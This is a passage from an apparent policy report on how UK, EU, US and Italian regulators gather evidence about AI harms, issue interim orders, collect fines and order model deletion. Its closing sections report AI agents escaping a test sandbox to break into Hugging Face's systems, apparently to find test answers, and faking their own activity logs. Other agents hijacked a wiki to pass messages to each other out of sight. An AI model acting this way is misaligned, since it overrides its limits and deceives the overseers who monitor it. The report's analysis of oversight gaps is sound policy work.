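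Ofcom expects to use a company's separate test environment where one exists, to avoid disturbing ordinary users. A chatbot's test environment may lack users' stored memories, so testing there could miss the fault. Ofcom can use the live system if the test environment is unsuitable, as it probably would be in a case like the girl's.

For questions that need more expertise, Ofcom can appoint a "skilled person" to write a report, or make the company appoint one Ofcom has approved. The company pays either way. The Act requires anyone who supplies relevant services to the company to help the expert, which could be very useful in the Grok case because xAI supplies the chatbot that X uses. But Ofcom can compel interviews only with current and former staff of the service it is investigating. In the X investigation, it can make an X engineer answer questions but, on the Act's wording, not someone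 who has only ever worked for xAI.

The ICO can question people at both companies because it is investigating both. Its powers under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 to compel interviews and expert reports took effect on 5 February 2026, two days after it opened the case. *Data Use and Access Act factsheet*, a government summary, confirms that the ICO can demand documents as well as information.

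An interview can fill gaps in the files. An engineer might remember which version of a filter was running on a particular day, or why the company decided against a stricter one. But the amended *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018) limits what she must disclose. She need not reveal legal advice about data protection. She can also refuse to answer if the answer would expose her to prosecution for most crimes outside data protection law, such as possessing an illegal image that she made during a test. Prosecutors generally can't use her answers against her in a data protection case unless she later contradicts what she said.

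The ICO's expert reports resemble those that British financial regulators have long used. Data Protection Report's *UK data protection reform* (2025), a law firm's commentary, explains that the company under investigation nominates the expert and the ICO can reject its choice. This veto matters because an expert whom the company picks and pays may be lenient. The ICO could already enter premises, demand particular documents and observe a company processing data.

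In June, the ICO's *One year on* (2026) said the regulator wanted to publish guidance on the new powers before using them, but would use them earlier "where necessary for the most serious cases". An inquiry into pictures of women and children undressed seems serious enough to qualify.

The tools differ in whether they can reach the model and its training records or only what people have written and remember about them.

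| Tool | Old versions of the model | Training records |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's retention order to X | Uncertain, since xAI develops the model | Only those that X holds |
| AI Act log duties | No, because logs record only what a system did | No, though a separate duty preserves documents that describe the training |
| Ofcom's demands for information and tests | Through a test, if the company can still run the version | Yes, if they bear on a duty under the Online Safety Act |
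| Ofcom's remote viewing | Only if the company can still run the version | No, because viewing shows a system at work |
| Expert reports for Ofcom or the ICO | If the company kept them and the expert needs them | Yes, within the regulator's mandate |
| Interviews | No, only what staff can say about them | No, only what staff can say about them |

The FTC's civil investigative demands mainly produce documents and testimony, while the European Commission can examine a model's weights when it evaluates the model under the AI Act. Neither power lets a regulator recover a version that the developer has deleted.

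Some tools also apply to fewer companies than others. Ofcom can ask for information from almost anyone who seems to have it, including a developer that only supplies a model to someone else's service. But its power to view systems remotely and the Act's criminal penalties for destroying information do not apply to such a developer.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can authorise changes to an AI device in advance. This makes it less important to reconstruct an old version. The company selling the device would ordinarily need new authorisation before each significant change. But if it submits a "predetermined change control plan" with its original application, and the FDA authorises the device and the plan together, it can make the changes in the plan without applying again.

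The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) says a plan should have three parts. First, the company describes the specific changes it intends to make. It then explains how it will develop and test each change, including the results a new version must achieve before release. Finally, it assesses the changes' benefits and risks and explains how it will control the risks.

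According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the maker of Fibresolve, software that helps to diagnose a lung-scarring disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, updated its diagnostic model under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the same targets as the old one for detecting the disease and for correctly ruling it out. The maker put each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, so the model could not score well by recognising a patient it had already seen. Before release, the maker also checked that the new version did no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

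If Fibresolve later missed cases, an investigator would have a written standard and the test results for both versions. She would still want to know what happened to the patients, but she could start by checking whether the company had followed its plan. Departing from the plan can itself be illegal. According to FDA guidance, a departure would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", legal terms for products that companies may not sell. The FDA could then ask a court to stop the sales or have the devices seized. The law also lets the FDA require a company to notify it if a device does not work as the plan intended.

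The plans also leave a fixed point for comparison. Many new devices reach the American market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change plan, the new device's maker must compare it with the version that the FDA reviewed, before any changes under the plan. Without this rule, each device could be slightly worse than the last and still pass.

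Most AI devices do not have such a plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of the 168 devices the FDA authorised in 2024, or 16.7%, had one. Similarly, under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems that keep learning after release do not need a new assessment for changes that the provider planned and documented at the first one.

The method would be harder to extend to chatbots. Fibresolve performs one task with a measurable error rate, while people use a general chatbot for thousands of purposes. The FDA can also require a plan because it controls whether the device goes on sale, and no British regulator has that power over the companion chatbot. A legislature could still require plans for specific dangers. For example, before each model change, the company might have to show that the new model gave no harmful advice in 2,995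 varied conversations about prescribed medicines, including long ones.

A company could easily game such a test by trying many models. A model that gives harmful advice once in 1,000 tries would have a 5% chance of passing. If the company tested 20 equally faulty models, each on a fresh set of conversations, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed, and the company could release that model with a perfect score. The plan would therefore have to require the company to record every model it tests, including the ones that fail.

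## Can regulators stop a harm in time and make penalties count?

A regulator can have the evidence and still act too late. Suppose tests in the epilepsy case showed the companion chatbot telling one teenager after another to stop taking prescribed tablets. If the consumer regulator then took two years to reach a decision, the chatbot could keep giving that advice until then. Some people therefore think better orders matter more than new institutions. They would keep the existing agencies, let them stop a product sooner, and make sure companies pay their fines.

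According to *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026), supporters of the Act often complain that Ofcom avoids risk, reads the Act too narrowly, lacks strong enough powers, or all three.

### What usually follows an AI harm

*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) counted what happened after 1,060 incidents in the AIAAIC repository, a public list of AI controversies that volunteers compile mainly from news reports.

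| What followed | Incidents | Who most often did it |
|---|---|---|
| A public statement by those responsible | 541 (51%) | AI companies (489) |
| An investigation | 357 (34%) | Regulators and other public bodies (220) |
| Removal of content or a product recall | 121 (11%) | AI companies (97) |
| A fine, prosecution or other punishment | 114 (11%) | Regulators and other public bodies (101) |
| Compensation | 65 (6%) | AI companies (53) |
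| The end of a product or feature | 47 (4%) | AI companies (39) |

Public bodies investigated about twice as often as they punished anyone. The study doesn't show how many investigations led to a punishment, and some presumably found nothing wrong. News reports skew towards famous cases, so punishment may be even rarer among incidents that got no coverage. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, labelled most of the incidents. Its labels matched those of human coders on 87% of a sample, so the figures for rare outcomes could be quite inaccurate.

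When a harm was stopped, it was usually the company that stopped it. Regulators still matter, because a company may withdraw a feature after an official starts asking about it, as X did with Grok in January 2026. But a company that withdraws a feature voluntarily can bring it back.

### The orders Ofcom wants

The Online Safety Act already lets Ofcom ask a court to order payment companies, advertisers or search engines to stop dealing with a service, or to order internet providers and app stores to block it. Ofcom calls these business disruption measures. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter of 6 October to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, Griffiths (2026) suggested how Parliament could strengthen them.

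Ofcom can currently start the court process only while a site is breaking its duties. A site can avoid an order by blocking British visitors (geo-blocking) and let them back in later. Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, suggested dropping the requirement that the breach be continuing, so that Ofcom could seek a pre-emptive order against a site that has withdrawn but could easily return.

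Ofcom would also like to be able to seek these measures against a company for not paying a fine. A site that has geo-blocked Britain or introduced proper age checks currently faces no such order, even if it never pays the fine for its earlier breach.

The most important change for AI is to interim orders. Ofcom must currently show that a company is probably failing to comply, and that the risk and severity of the harm make it wrong to wait until the investigation ends. Griffiths wrote that this takes about as much evidence as a full order. Under the suggested test, Ofcom would need grounds to suspect a breach, urgency, and a risk of serious harm to the public interest. Ofcom could probably have met that test for X in January, when Grok was publicly posting undressed pictures of real people. Nine months later, Ofcom was still working out whether it had reasonable grounds to believe that X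 had broken the law.

Griffiths also asked for procedural changes, including express permission for "dynamic orders", which would cover new copies of a blocked site without another court application. This would help with undressing apps, whose operators can put the same tool on a new web address in minutes.

Even with all these changes, Ofcom would depend on a court, and Griffiths did not expect that to be particularly quick. The letter therefore raised the possibility of a new power for Ofcom itself to require interim action from a company in an urgent case. Griffiths said the power would need appropriate limits and safeguards but did not propose any.

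None of this would extend Ofcom's mandate. An interim order has to rest on a duty that the company may be breaking. Faster orders would therefore help against X, but they wouldn't help the girl with epilepsy, because the companion chatbot's maker has no duty under the Act.

### Unpaid fines

Ofcom had by then imposed 31 fines on 11 providers under the Act, totalling more than £7 million. Two of the providers had paid, and their payments came to £135,000, less than 2% of the total.

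Griffiths explained that Ofcom's early cases had focused on small, mostly overseas services that pose particular risks. If a company has assets in Britain, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send bailiffs. Otherwise it may need investigators abroad to find out who owns the site and what assets they have, and then a foreign court willing to recognise the British judgment. Some providers have deliberately set themselves up in places where company registers reveal little.

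Two weeks later Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told MPs that four of the sites had blocked British visitors and three were still running unchanged, according to a political blog quoted in Tsai (2026). That paper, *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*, also quotes a lawyer for the message board 4chan, who argues that Ofcom cannot enforce the Act in America and points to two bills in Congress that would let Americans sue foreign regulators over such orders. "Defeat" is too strong, because Ofcom is still pursuing the debts, and a child in Britain is better off when a dangerous site blocks British visitors, whether or not the site pays.

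A fine can change a company's behaviour before it is paid. On 4 September, Ofcom (2026) announced a £700,000 fine for a pornography provider that had no age checks, and by then the site had introduced them. Ofcom fined the same provider only £30,000 for ignoring a legally binding information request. If fines usually followed that ratio, a company with damaging records would have good reason to ignore the request and accept the smaller fine.

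Unpaid fines also weaken deterrence. If a company expects to pay only a share *r* of a fine *F*, the fine deters it only when *p* × *r* × *F* is larger than *G*, where *p* is again the chance of proof and *G* the gain from the breach. If the chance of proof is 50% and the company has a 2% chance of paying in full, deterring a breach worth £1 million would take a fine of more than £100 million. Few of the small sites on Ofcom's list could earn enough for such a fine to make sense, so blocking is a more credible threat to them.

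Griffiths expects larger companies to be more likely to pay, since most have assets in Britain. Ireland's experience suggests they may go to court first. Its data protection authority had imposed about €2.8 billion in fines by mid-2024, according to PPC Land, but the campaign group noyb said in 2025 that the authority had collected only 0.6% of its fines against major companies. Billions were under appeal. A large company may win its appeal, but if it loses, it will normally have to pay, unlike a company that has disappeared.

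### What each regulator can order

For each regulator, the table lists the strongest quick order available and the maximum penalty. Percentages are of worldwide annual turnover, and where there are two figures, the higher one applies.

| Regulator | Quickest binding order | Speed | Proof needed | Penalty cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | A court's interim restriction or block | Depends on the court | A probable breach, and harm too serious to wait | £18 million or 10% |
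| ICO | An urgent enforcement notice, which it issues itself | Can take effect after 24 hours | The ICO is satisfied that there is a breach | £17.5 million or 4% |
| CMA, consumer law | A court's interim enforcement order | Depends on the court | The CMA would probably win a full order, and the conduct should stop at once | £300,000 or 10% |
| European Commission, Digital Services Act | Interim measures against the largest platforms and search engines | Potentially days | An apparent breach, and urgent risk of serious damage to users | 6% |
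| European Commission, AI Act rules for models | A request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | No emergency procedure | Usually an evaluation first | €15 million or 3% |
| Italy's data protection authority | A limit or ban on processing personal data, which it issues itself | Immediate | An apparent breach | €20 million or 4% |
| FTC | A federal court's temporary order | Often days | Reason to believe that a breach is happening or about to happen, and a likely win in court | Usually nothing for a first breach of section 5, otherwise $53,088 per violation at the 2025 rate |
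| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | No emergency order to stop a model | Depends on a lawsuit | A breach of the law's own duties | $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million in New York, rising to $3 million for later violations |

A company with $10 billion in turnover could be fined up to $1 billion by Ofcom under the Online Safety Act and $400 million by the ICO under data protection law, based on the caps in Macfarlanes' account of the Grok investigations. The maximum would be $600 million under the Digital Services Act and $300 million under the AI Act's rules for models. One violation of California's frontier law could cost the company $1 million, or 0.01% of its turnover, so it would probably care more about the bad publicity than the fine.

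A regulator that can impose larger fines can't necessarily act faster. The ICO's maximum fine is lower than Ofcom's, but the ICO can issue an urgent notice without going to court. The AI Act lets the Commission have a model withdrawn, but the Commission may need months of testing before it can use this drastic power safely.

The Commission has shown that threatening interim measures can work. On 22 April 2024 it opened a case about TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users in France and Spain for watching videos, and said it intended to suspend the rewards because they might be addictive, especially for children. TikTok suspended them two days later. It then promised to withdraw them permanently, and the Commission made that promise binding in August. But the Commission took two years to reach its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, and that case did not concern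 Grok.

### Italy's emergency orders

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has used emergency orders against AI companies more readily than any other regulator in Europe. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, lets such authorities limit or ban the processing of personal data. A chatbot has to process whatever its users type, so an order not to process Italians' data in effect closes the service in Italy.

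In February 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. The chatbot had no real age check and kept talking to users who said they were children. The Garante suspended the order that June on condition that Luka made changes. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million and found that the age checks were still inadequate. The emergency order had drawn a quick response from the company but had not permanently fixed the problem.

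On 20 March 2023 a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, citing the breach, the lack of age checks and doubts about whether OpenAI could lawfully train on personal data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy. On 11 April the Garante set conditions for its return, and the service was back by the end of the month.

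Within those weeks OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people object to the use of their data in training and introduced an age check, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The Garante also fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. According to PPC Land, the court relied on the GDPR's "one-stop shop", under which the authority in the country where a company has its main European base leads on cross-border cases. OpenAI had no European base when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. In February 2024 the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's European base. The court held that an unfinished case must then move to the new lead authority, and that the Garante could no longer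 impose a fine.

The Garante had argued that this rule covered only continuing breaches, not those already over. The court replied that a judge would then have to examine the breach to decide who could investigate it. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the European Law Blog, finds the court's reasoning unpersuasive and warns of an enforcement gap in which a company under investigation could open an office in another country and force the case to start over. OpenAI set up its Irish company four days after the data breach, before the Garante's first order, and the court made no finding about OpenAI's motives.

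The ruling leaves emergency orders largely intact. Even when another country's authority leads a case, the GDPR lets a national authority take urgent provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months. Italy could therefore still suspend a chatbot, but a longer suspension would need action by the lead authority or a joint decision by Europe's data protection authorities.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, sent questions to the Chinese developer DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, the day after its chatbot unsettled the stock market. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy, had removed its app from Italian app stores and was not subject to European law, but the Garante found that Italians could still use the website. On 30 January it banned the two companies behind the service from processing Italians' data. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*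 (2025) made the ban effective as soon as the companies received it. The Garante opened a full investigation at the same time, so the ban came before most of the fact-finding.

A year later the ban was still in force. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) contrasts it with the case in South Korea, where DeepSeek admitted it had overlooked the country's privacy law and suspended new downloads of its app in February. It then added an age check, let users keep their conversations out of training and stopped sending what they typed to another Chinese company. The app was back in South Korean app stores ten weeks after the suspension.

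Christakis and Raj think that DeepSeek took the South Korean regulator more seriously partly because that regulator had already ordered the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. South Korea may also have been a more valuable market. A ban puts pressure on a company only if it wants to return to the country, as OpenAI did.

Even so, narrow orders sometimes worked on DeepSeek in Europe. On 21 May 2025 the Greek authority ordered it to appoint an EU representative, a legal contact that foreign companies must have, and DeepSeek did so a week later. The order was easy to obey and gave the company nothing to dispute.

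Italy's competition authority meanwhile had a separate case about DeepSeek's false answers, which it closed after the company promised to warn users better, according to PYMNTS's *Italy Closes Antitrust Probe Into DeepSeek After AI Disclosure Commitments* (2026). The authority favoured warnings that stay on the screen in the user's own language, according to GALA, a network of advertising lawyers. It negotiated these warnings even though another Italian authority had already banned the chatbot from handling Italians' data.

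The Garante has also used a provisional order against Clothoff, an app that generates fake nude images from photographs of people and belongs to a company in the British Virgin Islands (Garante Privacy, 2026). Data protection law covered the creation of the images, which Ofcom could not investigate in the case of standalone Grok. But if the company ignores the order, the Garante will have as much trouble finding it as Ofcom has finding its debtors.

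The Garante's fines can be small. In July 2026 it fined the company behind Character.AI €158,000 for faults that included weak protection for children and a late assessment of the risks to people's data, according to Radiocor's *AI: sanzione Garante Privacy per Character.AI* (2026). The GDPR would have allowed a fine of €20 million or more.

### The FTC after AMG Capital

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can often stop a practice quickly but struggles to make a company pay for it. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets it ask a federal court for a temporary order during a case and a permanent injunction at the end. For decades, courts also used this section to make companies refund customers and give up the profits from the practice.

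The Supreme Court ended this in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). A lower court had ordered Scott Tucker, whose companies had misled people about the cost of payday loans, to pay about $1.27 billion. The Court held unanimously that section 13(b) allows injunctions, which are orders to do or stop doing something, but not orders to repay money.

The FTC can still get refunds by a longer route. It can first bring a case before its own administrative judge and obtain an order to stop the practice. It can then sue for refunds if a reasonable person would have known that the practice was dishonest or fraudulent. That test would be hard to meet in the epilepsy case, because a company can be careless about what its chatbot says about medicines without being dishonest.

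Civil penalties go to the government rather than to customers, and for a first offence the FTC usually needs more than section 5. It can seek them mainly in these situations:

- The company has broken an earlier FTC order against it.
- It has knowingly broken an FTC rule on a particular practice, or a law that the FTC enforces in the same way, such as the one on collecting data from children under 13.
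- It knew that the FTC had already found the practice unlawful in a contested case, even one against somebody else.

The companion chatbot's maker would probably avoid a fine if this were its first case. The girl is fifteen, so the children's data law does not protect her, and no FTC rule covers medical advice from chatbots. The FTC could get an injunction, but it could fine the company only if the company later violated the injunction.

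Congress can let the FTC seek penalties for a first violation when it legislates against a particular harm. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove an intimate image, including one made with AI, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. Failing to do so counts as breaking an FTC rule, which makes those penalties available. The law helps a woman whose AI-generated nude image is on X, but it does not stop Grok from making another.

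### Orders to delete a model

The FTC has also made companies delete AI models built with data they should not have had. In January 2021 it announced a settlement with Everalbum, which had allegedly misled users of its photo app about face recognition and kept the photographs of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum paid no fine, but it had to delete those photographs and the face recognition models it had developed with users' pictures and had wanted to sell.

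The following year, the FTC settled with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that had collected children's data without their parents' permission. WW paid $1.5 million and had to destroy any algorithms derived from the data. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete its face recognition models and stop using the technology for surveillance for five years, after its system wrongly marked customers as likely shoplifters.

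Deletion prevents a company from keeping the benefit of a breach, which a small fine may not do. It fits best where the data was the problem. Destroying a whole language model because it gives dangerous advice about epilepsy would be excessive if a filter could stop the advice. Deletion could also destroy the evidence, so a regulator would be wise to have an independent expert keep a copy first.

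These three orders came from settlements, so they do not show that a court would order deletion if a company fought it. Everalbum's models were also far cheaper to replace than a frontier model, so a frontier developer would have much more reason to fight. It would argue that a few unlawfully collected documents among trillions of words could not justify destroying the whole model.

### The case against speed

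A regulator that acts quickly can make mistakes. When Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, suspended ChatGPT in 2023, *ChatGPT interdit en Italie* (Wery, 2023) criticised the decision as rushed and poorly reasoned, and said it missed the fundamental questions about AI and data protection. The changes OpenAI made suggest the Garante had found real faults, but millions of people may lose a useful service while a regulator works out how serious such faults are.

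A regulator that suddenly closed a companion chatbot could hurt the dependent users it meant to protect, so it might have to warn them and arrange support first. In February 2023, the month of the Italian order, Luka removed erotic conversations from Replika, and many adult users described something close to grief. It is unclear how far the order influenced the change.

Smith, an internet lawyer who thinks the Online Safety Act has defective foundations, argues more broadly that people must be able to predict what the law requires of them, and that some of the Act's supporters would rather give Ofcom a "litigation-proof cudgel" to use against any technology company it dislikes. Sudden orders also put users' rights at risk, because a platform that fears one may remove lawful posts to be safe, and the people who wrote them have no part in the case.

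The companies affected would often be small. Smith cites a government estimate that the Act would cover 25,000 British providers, of which 80% had fewer than ten employees. A volunteer who runs a discussion forum cannot hire lawyers over a weekend to answer an urgent order. Ofcom told the Lords committee that it has to consult, gather robust evidence, respect human rights and let companies respond, and that these requirements slow it down.

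Censorship is the most serious danger of letting regulators act quickly, because a government that wanted to silence a chatbot before an election could describe the chatbot's answers as an urgent harm. A power to act quickly against particular illegal content would be much harder to abuse than a general power to prevent harm.

How much proof a regulator should need depends on what it wants to stop. Let *q* be the chance that the product is unlawful and dangerous, *H* the weekly harm it does if it is, and *C* the weekly loss from wrongly stopping it. An interim order does more good than harm if *q* × *H* is larger than (1 − *q*) × *C*, so *q* must be above *C* / (*C* + *H*).

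If closing a companion chatbot by mistake would do four times as much harm as leaving a dangerous one running, the regulator should be at least 80% sure that the chatbot is dangerous before closing it. If the regulator instead ordered the company only to stop answering questions about prescribed medicines and to refer users to a pharmacist, and a mistaken order would do a quarter as much harm as the danger, 20% would be enough. Nobody can measure these harms exactly, and a formula can't fully account for freedom of expression. But the comparison supports a low standard of proof for narrow orders and a high one for closing a service, whereas Griffiths's suggested test would apply to both kinds of order.

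Regulators can sometimes get quick results by going to court. In August 2024, Ireland's data protection authority made an urgent application to the High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended in September, about a month after it began. The Cross-Border Data Forum notes that no lead authority had used such powers on AI before.

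This weakens the case for letting Ofcom make interim orders without a court, but not the case for lowering the standard of proof in court. If Parliament gave Ofcom that power, it could limit each order to a few days unless a judge approved an extension, so a company with a harmless product would lose days rather than months.

### When anyone can download the model

A ban on a service cannot recall a model whose weights are already public. DeepSeek published its R1 model under a licence that lets anyone copy and modify it. In the nine months after R1's release, Italy banned DeepSeek's service and other governments removed it from official devices. Worldwide downloads of DeepSeek's models from the site Hugging Face rose by 960% over the same period, according to an American government estimate that Christakis and Raj cite.

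The figure doesn't prove that the bans failed. Downloads don't measure regular use, and nobody knows how many there would have been without the bans. DeepSeek's chatbot remained little used in North America and Europe, while Microsoft's researchers estimated its market share at 43% in Russia and 56% in Belarus, where American services are restricted. The chatbot was also free and came installed on some Chinese phones.

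Whether a ban still helps depends on the harm. The Garante was worried about what DeepSeek did with Italians' personal data, which it stored in China. An Italian company that runs the model on its own computers doesn't have to send DeepSeek any data, so published weights do little to undermine that order. If the danger comes from the model's answers, a copy is as dangerous as the original, and anyone who has one can remove the developer's safeguards.

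In that situation the regulator has to turn to the companies that make the model easy to get. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner notified Apple and Google that DeepSeek's app was illegal content, and asked them to consider blocking it in Germany. Christakis and Raj call this creative but risky, because it leaves two private companies to judge a complicated data protection dispute. Blocking the app also does nothing about phones that come with DeepSeek already installed.

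An order to delete a model has the same limit, because it binds the developer but not the thousands of people who have copies. Blocking a service still helps, because most people won't set up a model themselves. Someone determined to make a fake nude of a colleague could run an image generator on a good home computer, but someone who would do it only with a one-click app might not bother once the app was gone.

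## Can information powers reach models that have not been released?

A model that anyone can download is hard to recall, but regulators at least know it exists. They may know nothing about a model that its developer uses only internally. Consumer regulators find most of their cases through complaints, news reports and products they can try for themselves. The girl with epilepsy had a family who could complain, and Grok posted its pictures where anyone could see them. A model used only internally has no customers to complain and leaves little in public view. The people most likely to notice a problem are employees, who usually have to keep the company's secrets.

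*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why unreleased models can be riskier than released ones. Developers often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, because the refusals that protect the public hinder researchers. An internal model may also be able to read the company's code, start training runs and give instructions to other AI systems. Developers use such models to help build the next ones, so events inside the company affect the models the public gets later.

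### The jurisdiction problem

An agency normally establishes that a company falls under its law, demands the facts, and then decides whether there was a breach. Kwon and Casper point out that the agency can't complete the first step with an internal model. To show that the law applies, it needs to know how much computing power went into the model, what the model can do and what staff use it for. But it can't compel the company to reveal any of this until it has shown that the law applies.

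Their clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would require developers of advanced models to give the US Department of Energy their code, training data and weights on request. This would be a much stronger power than any in California's law, but the department would first have to know which developers to ask. The bill would also ban developers who have not complied from deploying a model, but it defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody. A company that used its model only internally could therefore ignore the duty for years without triggering the ban.

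The problem is worst when the developer itself is unknown. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are well known to train frontier models, so an agency with the power to ask questions before it suspects a breach could write to them every month. It would still have to know what to ask about, and it can tell little about which models a developer is running just from knowing that the developer exists.

### Internal models under existing laws

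The EU AI Act may cover internal models indirectly. Its duties on general-purpose models apply once a developer places a model on the market. But a company can put an AI *system* into service for its own use, and a recital to the Act says that a model built into such a system should count as placed on the market. Connecting an internal model to tools and company data would usually make it part of a system. Kwon and Casper therefore think the Act covers most internal models used for real work in the EU. They also think the exemption for scientific research would not protect a developer that uses a model to speed up its commercial work.

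No court has tested this reading, and it may not help if the model runs only in California. The Commission would also receive little information unless it asked. Under the code of practice, a developer must submit a detailed report on a model's abilities and test results when it places the model on the market. For a purely internal model, according to Kwon and Casper, the Commission mainly gets the developer's general safety framework. This seems to conflict with their reading of the recital, because a model that counts as on the market would presumably need the detailed report too.

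California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal with internal use more directly, in nearly identical terms. A large developer must explain in its published framework how it assesses catastrophic risks from internal use. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that these risks include a model getting around the company's own oversight. The developer must also send the state a confidential summary of these assessments every quarter.

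Both laws require a developer to review its assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. It could mean the number of staff who use the model, the hours it runs, or how far the company relies on its work. The developer also decides which changes to a model are large enough to disclose. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that a company assesses in January, then retrains daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March the model might be able to do far more, although no single change was big enough to report. The company might mention this in its next quarterly summary, but without the test data the state would need to check it.

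### Who learned of the Hugging Face incident, and when

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release.

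| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet without permission during training | One team at OpenAI |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage | Its security staff, who do not grasp the wider problem |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | The public, but not who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects unusual activity and connects it to Hugging Face | OpenAI's investigators |
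| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a full report, and METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, publish another | The public |

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that OpenAI said it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Outsiders can't tell whether other developers had no escapes or had some and didn't disclose them.

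California did not require OpenAI to report. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told state lawmakers on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" in SB 53, as Mission Local reported. O’Melveny, a law firm, lists what the law counts as a critical safety incident:

- death or injury after someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights
- harm from a catastrophic risk
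- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model
- a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring

Nobody was hurt, so only SB 53's provision on deception could have applied. There was some evidence of deception, since METR found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. But the law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out, and it requires the deception to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. KQED takes the exclusion to cover OpenAI's test. This is debatable, because OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack other systems, not their ability to deceive OpenAI.

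Even if the incident had qualified, the report might have come too late to be useful. SB 53's 15-day deadline, counted from OpenAI's discovery on 20 July, would have fallen on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly. If the 15 days had run from the warning signs in late May, the state would have heard by mid-June, almost a month before the agents reached Hugging Face, but in May there was no serious harm to report. To catch such problems early, a law has to require reports of near misses as well as accidents. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents, and that the state needs stronger outside assessment of models.

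The position in Europe is less clear. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that there was no clear channel for reporting the incident to the AI Office, because the AI Act excludes testing before release and applies its incident duty to models already on the market. Kwon and Casper, writing before the incident, thought the code of practice would require reports even on models that a developer never releases. But the code can't extend the Act to models the Act doesn't cover. According to OpenAI (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the incident alongside the research model. If OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol in Europe, it might at least have had to report what that model did.

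OpenAI did file a report with the Commission about a separate incident, in which its agents took over a disused German wiki and used it to pass messages to each other for two months. Outside researchers found the agents there, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, and nobody has said which duty OpenAI filed it under. The code sets a deadline of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for other serious harms, but no obvious deadline for a model that misbehaves without causing measurable harm.

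### What officials could demand afterwards

American officials quickly found powers to use after the Hugging Face incident became public. On 3 August a coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Their letter also directed the company to preserve all material relating to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Three weeks later Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena under section 8-19-9 of the Code of Alabama, part of an ordinary consumer protection law (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). California's attorney general also opened an investigation.

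Rep. Casar, a member of Congress acting alone, got less from OpenAI. In a follow-up letter from his office, he complained that the company had not released the logs he had asked for and had mostly referred him to material it had already published. He had only made a request, whereas a company that ignores a subpoena can end up in court.

Alabama's subpoena shows that a state can use a general law to request information about an internal model. OpenAI could still argue that a consumer statute does not cover a research test that involved no consumers. Alabama also knew to ask only because Hugging Face and OpenAI had published what they knew about the break-in.

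### Safety institutes without powers

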